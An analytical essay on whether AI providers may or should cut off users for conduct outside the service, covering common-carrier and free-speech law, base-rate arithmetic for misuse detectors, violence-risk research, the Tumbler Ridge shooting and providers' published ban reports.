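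In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use many social networks. The ruling applied only to the state, so Facebook could still exclude them under its own terms, and it does. Some statutes do bind private companies, such as the federal law against racial discrimination in making contracts, but that statute does not protect people excluded for a violent past or because another AI company banned them.

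A legislature could go further by making AI providers common carriers. A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or telephone company, that offers to carry people, goods or messages for the public and must therefore serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms. A telephone company ordinarily can't refuse a burglar a line on the grounds that he might call an accomplice.

When deciding whether a business is a common carrier, with a duty to serve the public, courts often ask whether it accepts all customers in practice. AI providers sell to almost anyone with a payment card, which favours treating them as common carriers, but they also reserve the right to refuse people. If that reservation were decisive, any company could escape the duty by adding a clause to its contract. Legislatures have often settled the matter by naming an industry in a statute. Congress hasn't done so for AI,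 and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even broadband companies fall outside the common-carrier rules in federal telecommunications law.

Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that imposed a similar duty on large social networks. The Texas law prohibited them from banning users for their viewpoints, including viewpoints expressed elsewhere, so it covered one kind of outside conduct. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority said that a company makes protected expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. It did not decide how the laws would apply to services such as direct messaging, or whether a state could treat the networks as common carriers.

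It is uncertain whether a state could require OpenAI to keep a convicted man's account open. Such a law would not change anything ChatGPT writes, so a court might see it as regulating a service rather than speech. OpenAI could reply that, unlike a telephone company, it produces one side of the conversation and can't be forced to speak to someone. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. If other courts took the same view, a duty to serve would be easier to defend.

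No federal statute gives anyone a right to use a frontier model. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, limits how the government may restrict people's use of computing, but it does not require companies to serve anyone. The federal government has meanwhile taken more interest in controlling models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discusses an executive order from June 2026 and what Conner calls a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear which models were covered.

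### When officials push

Officials may not force a company to drop a customer as punishment for the customer's views, even though the company may choose to drop that customer itself. The leading case began in 2018, when Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, told insurers and banks to review their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA) and, in a phrase quoted by the Cato Institute, "take prompt actions" to manage the risk. The NRA also alleged that she privately offered to go easier on one insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

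In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not coerce a company to punish or suppress the group's speech. A senator can therefore call it shameful that OpenAI serves a particular activist, but a regulator who hinted at investigating OpenAI unless it closed the activist's account would probably break the law.

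The protection is limited. It concerns punishment for speech, so the police could still warn a provider that a customer is building a bomb. Customers must also find out about the pressure, which usually happens in private, and show that it amounted to a threat. Even then they may get no money. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

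Companies can also give in before anyone threatens them. Cato suspects that this explains many account closures after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. One defence lawyer said the FBI and the Justice Department were "prodding financial institutions" to treat the defence's clients like domestic terrorists. A duty to serve would help because a provider could tell an official that it cannot close an account without a court order.

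### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

In summer 2025, Anthropic revoked API access for OpenAI, a customer that was also its main rival, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in "direct violation of our terms of service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson answered that the access had allowed for standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

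Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service", to train competing models, or to reverse engineer the service. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through developer access. Comparing a rival's answers with your own can reveal a safety flaw and show you how to improve your product. The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and that OpenAI called the cutoff disappointing because its own API remained available to Anthropic.

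This dispute was about how the service was used, and Anthropic justified its decision by citing its contract, not safety. Outsiders can learn little from the stated reasons here, because the same tests could count as safety research or product development, and each company stood to benefit from its own description. The dispute doesn't show that Anthropic disguised a commercial decision.

An earlier decision depended more on a fact outside the service. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the direct access of Windsurf, a coding startup, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. No one alleged that Windsurf had misused Claude, and Anthropic reduced its access largely because OpenAI might come to own it.

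When Anthropic announced its rule against Chinese-controlled companies that September, it warned both that such companies could serve hostile militaries and that they could use Claude to advance their own models and compete with American firms. The security and commercial concerns may both be sincere. An outside reviewer could not observe Anthropic's motives directly, but could ask whether it had treated a customer that was not a competitor the same way. If several providers jointly excluded a customer, that would also raise an antitrust question.

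### Dangerous customers and slow courts

A duty to serve could force a company to help someone it has good reason to fear. Suppose a man's brother sends OpenAI a recording in which the man describes the school he plans to attack. The man's chats with its model are about van hire and opening hours, which are not misuse by themselves. A strict duty would require OpenAI to keep answering him until a trial, which might be a year away.

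Supporters can reply that the provider should be able to suspend him immediately, as long as someone outside the company reviews the decision soon afterward.

1. The provider suspends the account when it has specific and credible evidence of serious harm, and calls the police if the danger is urgent.
2. It tells the customer why, unless this would endanger someone or spoil an investigation, and lets him download his files.
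3. Within five working days, an independent reviewer decides whether the evidence justifies keeping the account closed for now.
4. The provider restores the account after 30 days unless a court has extended the suspension.

The reviewer would only have to decide whether the recording is good enough evidence to keep the man waiting, not whether he is guilty. Courts can also act before a trial. In the California stalking case described earlier, the judge kept the man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing on a fixed date. The British banking rules similarly drop the notice period when a bank suspects crime.

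The cost of reviewing emergency suspensions depends on how often providers make them. If a company made 1,000 a month and each review took three hours, it would need about 20 full-time reviewers. A large provider could afford that, but a small one might not, so the duty to review should probably apply only to companies big enough for their refusals to matter. The reviewers would need to be independent of the provider even if it paid for them, perhaps through a fee to a common body.

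Thirty days will sometimes be too short. The police may believe the brother but lack the evidence for a charge, and the account would then reopen. The provider could keep monitoring the man's use of the model, but it would be taking a risk that a private company can now avoid. A duty to serve means accepting some cases like this, just as a telephone company keeps connecting calls for people the police suspect.

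The Cato Institute opposes turning banks into utilities that must serve everyone, because it believes private businesses should be free to choose their customers and bear the consequences. It would rather remove the rules that push banks to close accounts. For AI, this would mean limiting official pressure and letting competition correct bad decisions, which might work well as long as a banned customer can easily find an equally good model elsewhere.

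Relying on courts and statutes also gives governments more say over who may use AI. As with a list of grave crimes, someone would have to decide which countries' courts a provider should trust.

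## Does outside conduct predict misuse?

A court can establish that a man once built a bomb, but not whether he would use a model to build another. A provider that excludes him is predicting what he will do, and most predictions that someone will do something very rare are wrong, even when the test is good.

The problem is the base rate, the share of all users who would cause the harm being predicted. When it is tiny, there are so many harmless users that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

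### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 500 million users, and 500 of them are planning an attack, so the base rate is one in a million. Its detector scans everyone's conversations, correctly flags 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

- Planners flagged: 500 × 0.9 = 450.
- Harmless users flagged: 499,999,500 × 0.001, or about 500,000.
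- Share of flagged users who are planners: 450 ÷ 500,450, or about 0.09 per cent.

The last figure is the detector's positive predictive value. For every planner it finds, it also flags about 1,100 harmless people.

The same detector would look very reliable in a test with many dangerous cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict harmful behaviour by AI models, uses an estimate that 8 per cent of real queries are malicious. If 8 per cent of users were planning attacks, about 99 per cent of the detector's flags would be right. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a good score on one is weak evidence of how many flags will be correct in practice.

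Suppose the provider also checks for an outside signal, such as a public record of violent threats, and that half the planners have such a record but only 1 per cent of other users do. Among flagged users, 225 of the 450 planners and 5,000 of the 500,000 harmless people would then have a record. The chance that a flagged user with a record is a planner is therefore 225 ÷ 5,225, or about 4.3 per cent.

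That is a large improvement, but there are still 22 harmless people for each planner, and half the planners the detector caught are now excluded because they have no record.

The calculation also assumes that the two signals are independent, so that harmless users whom the detector flags are no more likely to have a record than other harmless users, and likewise for planners. This is doubtful. A man who posts furious threats on X probably also writes furiously to a chatbot, even if he would never hurt anyone. If 10 per cent of the harmless flagged users have a record, instead of 1 per cent, there are 50,000 of them and the chance falls to 0.45 per cent. If the outside signal only repeated what the detector had picked up, the chance would stay at 0.09 per cent. Dependence can also make the outside signal more useful. If the detector's mistakes fall mostly on novelists and chemistry students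 with unusually clean records, the outside signal separates them from the planners better than the factor of 50 suggests. A provider would have to measure how the two signals are related among the users it flags.

Without the detector, the record is nearly useless for identifying planners. Of the about 5 million people with a record, only 250 are planners, or one in 20,000.

A much rarer record would predict misuse better, which is the best statistical argument for a short list of grave acts. Suppose 2 per cent of the planners have a terrorism conviction, compared with one in 100,000 other users. Then 10 planners and 5,000 other users have one, so a user with a conviction has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being a planner. If the detector also flags that user, and the two signals are independent, the chance rises to about 64 per cent. But a rule based on such convictions would miss the other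 490 planners.

### When a ban is worth its cost

Whether 4.3 per cent is enough depends on what a ban costs and what it achieves. Let p be the chance that the user would cause the harm, H the size of that harm, e the share of it that a ban would prevent, and C the cost of wrongly excluding someone. A ban then prevents an expected harm of p × e × H, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worth it when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

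p > C/(C + eH)

The 80 per cent standard of proof mentioned earlier comes from the same arithmetic, but it deals with uncertainty about whether the person committed the act. In this case, p can be very low even when the provider is certain that they did.

Suppose the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban. If a ban prevents a tenth of the harm, e is 0.1 and the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If it prevents only a thousandth, because most attackers would find another way, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The next section discusses the real size of e.

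| What the provider knows | Planners | Harmless users | Chance of being a planner | Ban if e = 0.1? | Ban if e = 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside record only | 250 | 5,000,000 | 0.005% | No | No |
| Detector flag only | 450 | 500,000 | 0.09% | No, narrowly | No |
| Both, overlapping | 225 | 50,000 | 0.45% | Yes | No |
| Both, independent | 225 | 5,000 | 4.3% | Yes | No |

Two people could agree on every fact about a user and still disagree about whether to ban him, because only one of them thinks bans work.

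Lowering C changes the result more reliably than improving the detector. Suppose that losing detailed help with explosives is a hundredth as bad for a harmless user as losing the whole account. If the restriction prevents as much harm as a ban, the threshold at e = 0.001 falls from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The provider could then restrict everyone in the bottom two rows of the table, and the 5,000 or 50,000 innocent people among them could still get help with job applications and recipes. A restriction may prevent less harm than a ban, but even if it prevented only half as much, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent.

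The formula gives absurd results if H is large enough. If H is ten million times C and e is 0.1, the threshold is one in a million. That equals the base rate, so the formula implies that the provider should ban all 500 million users. Anyone who believes the harm is that large should withhold the capability from everyone who has not passed a check, instead of looking for suspicious customers.

### What a criminal record predicts

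My invented factor of 50 looks high compared with research on ordinary reoffending. In *Statement of Shawn D. Bushway* (2008), the criminologist put the risk of offending immediately after an arrest at up to ten times that of someone with no record. With a factor of ten, the 4.3 per cent in the example drops to about 0.9 per cent. For young first-time offenders, the difference disappears roughly six to eight years after the arrest.

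In *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction*, Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) later studied the convictions of more than a million people in North Carolina. Most people with one conviction did not get another. The risk of another conviction fell rapidly with time, and after long enough even people with extensive records looked much like those who had started with the lowest risk. They argue that anyone running a background check should estimate the risk on the day of the check, not on the day of the last conviction or release. A provider that found a customer's 2009 burglary conviction would therefore need to account for the years he had since gone without another.

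*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* reports that 40 to 60 per cent of people released from prison in rich countries typically reoffend within two years. That figure includes all kinds of offences, such as shoplifting, so it doesn't measure how many people would misuse an AI model.

A list of disqualifying crimes can include many that are poor predictors of reoffending. American airports bar people convicted of certain crimes in the past ten years from jobs with access to secure areas. Denver and Behlendorf (2021), in *Shifting Peaks and Cumulative Consequences*, tested that list on the records of about 756,000 people in New York State. Only half of the listed offences were followed by consistently higher arrest rates than unlisted offences. A narrower list would have spared about 39,000 people from automatic disqualification. They counted arrests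 for ordinary crimes, not sabotage of aircraft, so the list might better predict the danger it was written for. But they also note that most offenders commit various kinds of crime, which weakens the assumption that a person will repeat the one on his record.

### Professional risk assessment

Psychiatrists and prison staff have tried for decades to predict who will become violent. They use structured tools that score a person's history and circumstances or guide a professional's judgement. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 73 samples with 24,847 people in 13 countries. Of the people the violence tools rated moderate or high risk, 41 per cent went on to commit violence, compared with 9 per cent of those rated low risk.

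These figures come from groups in which about a third of people became violent, so they would not carry over to AI users. The tools gave a moderate or high rating to 92 per cent of the people who later became violent and 64 per cent of those who didn't, so the rating was only about 1.4 times as common among the violent. Leaving out everyone rated moderate risk raises that ratio to about three. If the same rates did apply to the 500 million users in the example, the tools would flag about 320 million harmless people.

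This comparison somewhat understates the predictive value of a criminal record. Most of the people in these samples were prisoners or psychiatric patients who already had a troubling history, so the 1.4 measures what an assessment adds to that history. Still, an assessment typically takes a team of professionals many hours. An AI company's staff would probably do worse with a news article and no interview.

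Fazel's team concluded that such tools should not be the sole basis for decisions on sentencing or release. They thought the tools were more useful for identifying people at low risk, but that does little for an AI provider because nearly all its users are at low risk.

Later reviews are no more encouraging. They mostly report the AUC, the chance that a random person who reoffends has a higher score than a random person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) found pooled AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for violence after discharge from secure hospitals, and rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in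 the larger independent studies. Tools tended to do better when their developers helped test them. Most studies did not report false positives, and in one study, a tool for sex offenders predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

The evidence is weakest for terrorism, which is closer to what AI companies fear. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 studies of six tools. No study assessed people first and then tracked who became violent. One tool, the TRAP-18, seemed to separate attackers from others quite well, but the researchers who tested it already knew how each case had ended, and their results varied widely. The review covers studies only through 2021.

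### Records of hacking

Hacking should be a better test, because a hacker's past conduct resembles the misuse that a provider wants to prevent. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people whom British police had referred to a prevention programme between 2017 and 2025. Only six (0.58 per cent) had a later proven offence under computer misuse law, while 144 (13.8 per cent) had a later proven offence of any kind.

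A provider that banned all 1,041 participants would have had proof that six of them later hacked. This doesn't establish that hackers rarely hack again, because police detect few of these offences, some participants had been in the programme for only months, and the programme was trying to change their behaviour. About four-fifths of the participants were under 18, and there was no comparison group.

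Persistent offenders are a better target for cutoffs. NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, describes a study of 66,553 hackers who had defaced websites and reported their attacks to a public archive. Most were active only for a limited time, but 2.9 per cent continued throughout the seven years studied and accounted for 68.5 per cent of the defacements. Dozens of attacks running up to last month are therefore much stronger evidence about someone today than a single defacement in 2014.

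### Warnings before mass shootings

Threat assessors, who judge whether a particular person is moving towards an attack, rely more on recent behaviour than on old criminal convictions. They look for signs such as planning, a growing fixation on a person or cause, and "leakage", or telling someone else about an intention to do harm.

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 American mass shooters from 1966 to 2019. Seventy-nine had revealed an intention to do harm, and 35 of those had specifically mentioned a shooting. Of the 13 who attacked schools for children up to 18, 12 had revealed an intention to do harm. Of the 79, 52 told someone in person and only ten did so online. Some of these attacks predate the internet, but a provider that searched social media for threats would evidently have missed most of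 the warnings unless someone such as a colleague or girlfriend had reported them.

A sample of attackers doesn't show how many people make similar threats but never attack anyone, which is the number a provider needs most. For *The Base Rate Study*, researchers tried to compare 125 lone terrorists with the general public by asking 2,108 members of the public about indicators that had been recorded for the attackers. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* notes that many people share the experiences and behaviour of mass shooters, but only a tiny fraction of them attack anyone.

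*Sharing information to stop mass shootings (SISMS)* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) examines 171 American mass public shootings from 1999 to 2024. Nearly two-thirds of the attackers had previous contact with the police, according to Kiowa County Press' *Most mass shooters show warning signs before attacks, study finds*. Bushway and colleagues estimate that roughly 30 per cent of all Americans have a criminal history. The comparison is crude, because contact with the police is a looser category than a criminal history, but it suggests that the rate among attackers was about twice the rate among Americans as a whole.

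A specific threat is probably a much better signal. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found that plans had been leaked to others significantly more often in averted cases than in completed ones, presumably because people who heard about the plans reported them. Providers therefore have good reason to take a credible warning about a named user seriously, even though searching everyone's past would be nearly worthless.

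### What is known about AI users

No AI company has published data on whether people with convictions, bans elsewhere or any other outside signal misuse its models more often than other customers do. The public evidence consists of individual cases.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a cluster of violent extremist cases linked to AI between January 2025 and early 2026. In one, a decorated US Army Special Forces soldier used ChatGPT before detonating a vehicle bomb in Las Vegas. A decorated soldier would look trustworthy in most background checks. Mother Jones (2026) interviewed threat assessment professionals who had seen troubled people use chatbots while focused on violence, and one thought more people might be vulnerable to this than the profession had expected. These cases show that some dangerous people use chatbots, but they can't show how well a provider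 could have identified those people beforehand, because each case was chosen after the person was known to be dangerous.

A provider could test whether past convictions are linked to misuse by comparing 1,000 accounts it had banned for planning violence with 100,000 ordinary ones. An outside research body would check how many people in each group had earlier convictions. If 10 per cent of the banned users had a violent conviction, against 2 per cent of the others, such convictions would be five times as common among banned users. Reviewers would have to decide the bans without knowing about the convictions, or the study would partly measure the reviewers' prejudice. In Europe, the researchers would also need a legal basis for handling criminal records.

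### Wrong names, uneven policing and false reports

Evidence of outside conduct is often inaccurate, and the errors affect some people more than others. The arithmetic so far has not accounted for these errors.

Suppose police in one district arrest people for minor disputes that officers elsewhere would ignore. As a result, 3 per cent of harmless residents there have a record, compared with 1 per cent in other places. Half of planners have a record wherever they live. In the heavily policed district, a record is therefore only about 17 times as common among planners as among harmless residents, and a flagged resident with a record has a 1.5 per cent chance of being a planner, compared with 4.3 per cent elsewhere. A provider that used the national figure would ban innocent people in that district three times as often, even though a record there is weaker evidence.

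For example, Denver and Behlendorf say a family scuffle can be recorded as an aggravated assault, depending on how the officers and the people involved get on. Bushway and colleagues recommend basing predictions on convictions instead of arrests, but say that even convictions will reflect the justice system's biases. Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022), in *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, also list embedded bias among legal scholars' concerns about risk tools.

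Mistaken identity is a simpler but common problem. The National Crime Agency searched police records by name and date of birth. When staff checked a sample of 162 results, they discarded 13 records because a different name or an implausible date of birth suggested the record belonged to somebody else. An AI company that knows a customer only by a username and a payment card would make many more of these mistakes.

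Once users know that a company bans people for outside conduct, a jealous rival or a violent former husband can easily hurt someone by making a false report. Some people already go as far as swatting, which is making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. Ten complaints about the same user may also come from one group chat, which would make them little stronger evidence than a single complaint.

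Defenders of outside signals reply that no sensible company would ban anyone on a raw match or an anonymous email. A trained person would review the case, confirm the identity and require a second source. Extra evidence does reduce mistakes. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports that adding a further stage of evidence to an AI agent's judgement cut false positives from 138 to 41 in a search for hijacked business accounts. Of those 41, 32 were legitimate businesses that had changed their language, content or target market, so those who behaved unusually for innocent reasons were still the hardest to clear.

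In the invented example, human review could achieve more than the outside record. If reviewers cleared 99 per cent of the 500,000 harmless users and kept 90 per cent of the 450 planners, 405 planners and 5,000 harmless users would remain, so 7.5 per cent of those remaining would be planners. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 83,000 hours, or around 46 people working for a year, which a large provider could afford.

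Passing the doubtful cases to the police would only shift this work to them. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* warns that a legal duty to report threats would encourage companies to report when in doubt, leaving the police to sort through many ambiguous referrals.

Knowing about a customer's outside conduct can also bias how a reviewer reads his conversations. A reviewer who has just read that a customer was convicted of assault may find his question about kitchen knives threatening. The conviction is then counted twice, once as evidence itself and again in how the reviewer interprets the chat. When an outside report prompts a review, a company can reduce this risk by having one person assess the conversations before learning what the report alleges, and a second person check whether the allegation is true.

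## Does cutting off an account prevent harm?

The case for any ban depends on what share of the harm it prevents, and nobody appears to have measured this for AI accounts. A ban prevents harm only if the model was making the harm more likely or worse, the person stays out, and whatever they use instead is less helpful. As an invented example, suppose the model's help accounts for a fifth of the danger someone poses, half of banned users return unnoticed, and four-fifths of the rest find something just as good. A ban would then prevent 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, of the harm.

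In the Tumbler Ridge case, the banned person came back.

### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

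OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered both whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not call the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, its vice president of global policy wrote in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

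The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, including those banned for violence, but it failed to detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, when eight people were already dead, and passed it to the police. Linking the two accounts had required information from outside the service.

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep improving its criteria for police referrals, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, direct users in distress to local help, and get better at catching banned users who return. None of these promises involved looking into what users do elsewhere. OpenAI had loosened the referral criteria some months earlier, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June account to police if it discovered the account under the new rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,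 later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

OpenAI admits that it banned the account, decided not to call the police and missed the second account. Much of the rest is in dispute, including what its reviewers thought in June 2025.

McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 suits by victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province. The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Thirty people who were at the shooting sued on September 2 and also alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the recommendation. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy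 officer, calling it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved. No court has tested either version.

British Columbia and the school board sued OpenAI on September 21. *B.C. sues OpenAI*, by the consultant Sharma (2026), reports that they make eight claims and want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other public costs. One claim is negligent entrustment, which usually involves lending something dangerous, such as a car, to someone the lender knows is unfit to use it. The province argues that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had already cut off for violent misuse. If that argument succeeds, a provider that bans someone for violence may also have to stop them from returning, which would give it a strong reason to check everyone's identity at sign-up.

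The province first claims that OpenAI should have warned the police. It relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist had told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman he had threatened, and he killed her about two months later.

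Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the shooting, argued in an October filing that ChatGPT had played a therapist's role for the attacker. OpenAI answered in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. The free speech argument applies much better to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to the claim that OpenAI's staff should have alerted the authorities.

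The therapist comparison is harder to settle. A therapist knows the patient's name and history, while OpenAI may know only an email address. But these reviewers were reading one person's violent conversations and had to decide what to do about her, which put them much closer to a therapist's position than to a telephone company's.

In the newest ruling, issued on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the attacker's conversations in their entirety, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, including of tactical advice on weapons, and set December 8 as the release date for the court documents. She has not ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning.

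### What the police already knew

In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers were working from conversations. Other people knew much more about the attacker, according to CTV News' *Here’s what we know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter*. Police had visited her home several times over several years because of her mental health, and had apprehended her for assessment under the Mental Health Act. They had also once seized guns from the house and returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. She had used an account on the gaming platform Roblox to create and share a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall. The simulation drew only seven visits, and Roblox removed the account the day after the real attack.

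None of this would have changed the ban, because OpenAI banned her anyway. A rule limited to a short list of serious acts would not have covered her, because the gun seizure led to no charges and a psychiatric assessment isn't misconduct. Excluding people for having had an assessment would penalise illness and give users a reason to avoid treatment.

Facts from outside the service could have changed OpenAI's decision about whether to contact the police. A reviewer reading violent scenarios from an unknown teenager might take them for fiction, but would probably worry more on learning that police had once taken guns from her home. OpenAI had no ordinary way to find that out, but it didn't need one because the police already had her history. If OpenAI had sent them the chats, they could have read them alongside that history without OpenAI seeing a medical or police record.

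It is uncertain whether a police visit in June 2025 would have saved anyone. In CTV News' *Lawyer weighs in on Tumbler Ridge gun seizures*, police say that they had never seized the main gun used at the school and don't know where it came from. Earlier police visits to the house had not prevented the attack, and this one would have come eight months before it. But officers could have searched for guns or had the shooter assessed again, while the ban could only affect her access to ChatGPT.

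### What companies report about their bans

AI providers regularly publish threat reports describing the criminals and propagandists they have found and banned. These reports are the main public evidence that bans disrupt misuse. But the companies are reporting their own successes, and the reports are better evidence that misuse took place than of what the bans achieved.

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record, a security news site, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI apparently had evidence from both inside and outside its service, since it could connect activity on ChatGPT with articles in real outlets, but it's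 hard to tell which evidence it had first. Some of the Russian claims had already spread far enough for officials to deny them, so the ban came late for those. The Iranians' social media comments had drawn little attention, so removing them prevented little harm. Without the ban, the fake articles might have kept coming. Counting later articles under the same names would give some evidence of whether the ban stopped them.

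Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's February report in which ChatGPT refused, before any ban, to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's first lead presumably came from activity on its own service, since the requests gave the user away. But OpenAI called the wider effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", and an operation of that size can get its reports edited elsewhere.

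The same report covered a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) says that the scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and, by OpenAI's estimate, probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. OpenAI could have found this use of ChatGPT in its own logs, though a victim's complaint could also have alerted it. The estimate doesn't measure how many people the ban protected. The ban might have spared a hundred or more people if the scammers needed two weeks to rebuild with another model, but almost nobody if they switched the same evening.

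A successful ban could matter most in preventing the development of biological weapons. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts that had used its models in ways that "could support" such work. The stated reason for the blocks was the accounts' activity on the service, which suggests but doesn't prove that the lead came from inside the company. The cautious wording is appropriate because much of the biology that would help someone build a weapon also helps people make vaccines. Anthropic may have stopped a weapons project or interrupted legitimate research. To tell which, investigators outside the company would have to find out who the users were and what they did next.

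The best evidence of harm averted comes from a referral to law enforcement. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages. When officers checked on the woman, she told them he had been pestering her by phone, text and social media since the break-up. She had saved screenshots, including some of threats. Officers arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

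*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a man who was arrested after he told ChatGPT about his plan to kill a woman and OpenAI reported him. OpenAI got the lead from his use of ChatGPT, but the confirmation came from the woman, whom OpenAI could hardly have interviewed. Nobody can say whether he would have killed her. According to the article, he told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. He was already stalking her, though, and the police could act on that. If OpenAI had only closed his account, he would still have had her phone number and could have kept stalking her.

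Providers could measure at least part of what their bans achieve. For minor offences such as spam, a company could ban half the offenders at random and only limit the other half's access. After 90 days, it could count how many in each group had broken the rules again, including through new accounts it had linked to them. Doing this with people who threaten to kill would be unethical, and the company would still not see what anyone did on other companies' services.

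### Coming back and moving on

How easily a banned person returns depends mostly on how much the provider knows about them. Rivals have used large numbers of fake accounts to copy Claude, which suggests that organised groups plan for bans and treat accounts as disposable. Bans should work better on people who act alone or on impulse, because many of them won't bother to try again. However, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, a teenager acting alone, tried again after she was banned.

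A banned user can also go to another company or run an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

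These gaps hardly matter for most misuse. A scammer who needs a friendly message in Indonesian, or a stalker who needs help searching, could manage with a model from 2025. The gaps matter when a capability is new. If a banned hacker has to wait six months for an open model that can find a certain kind of flaw, software makers have six months to find and fix such flaws first. The same delay helps less against a biological weapon, because people's vulnerability to it can't be fixed in six months, though governments and laboratories get some time to prepare.

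Losing an account is also more inconvenient than the lag alone suggests. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so most people would use them through a hosting company, which may have rules of its own.

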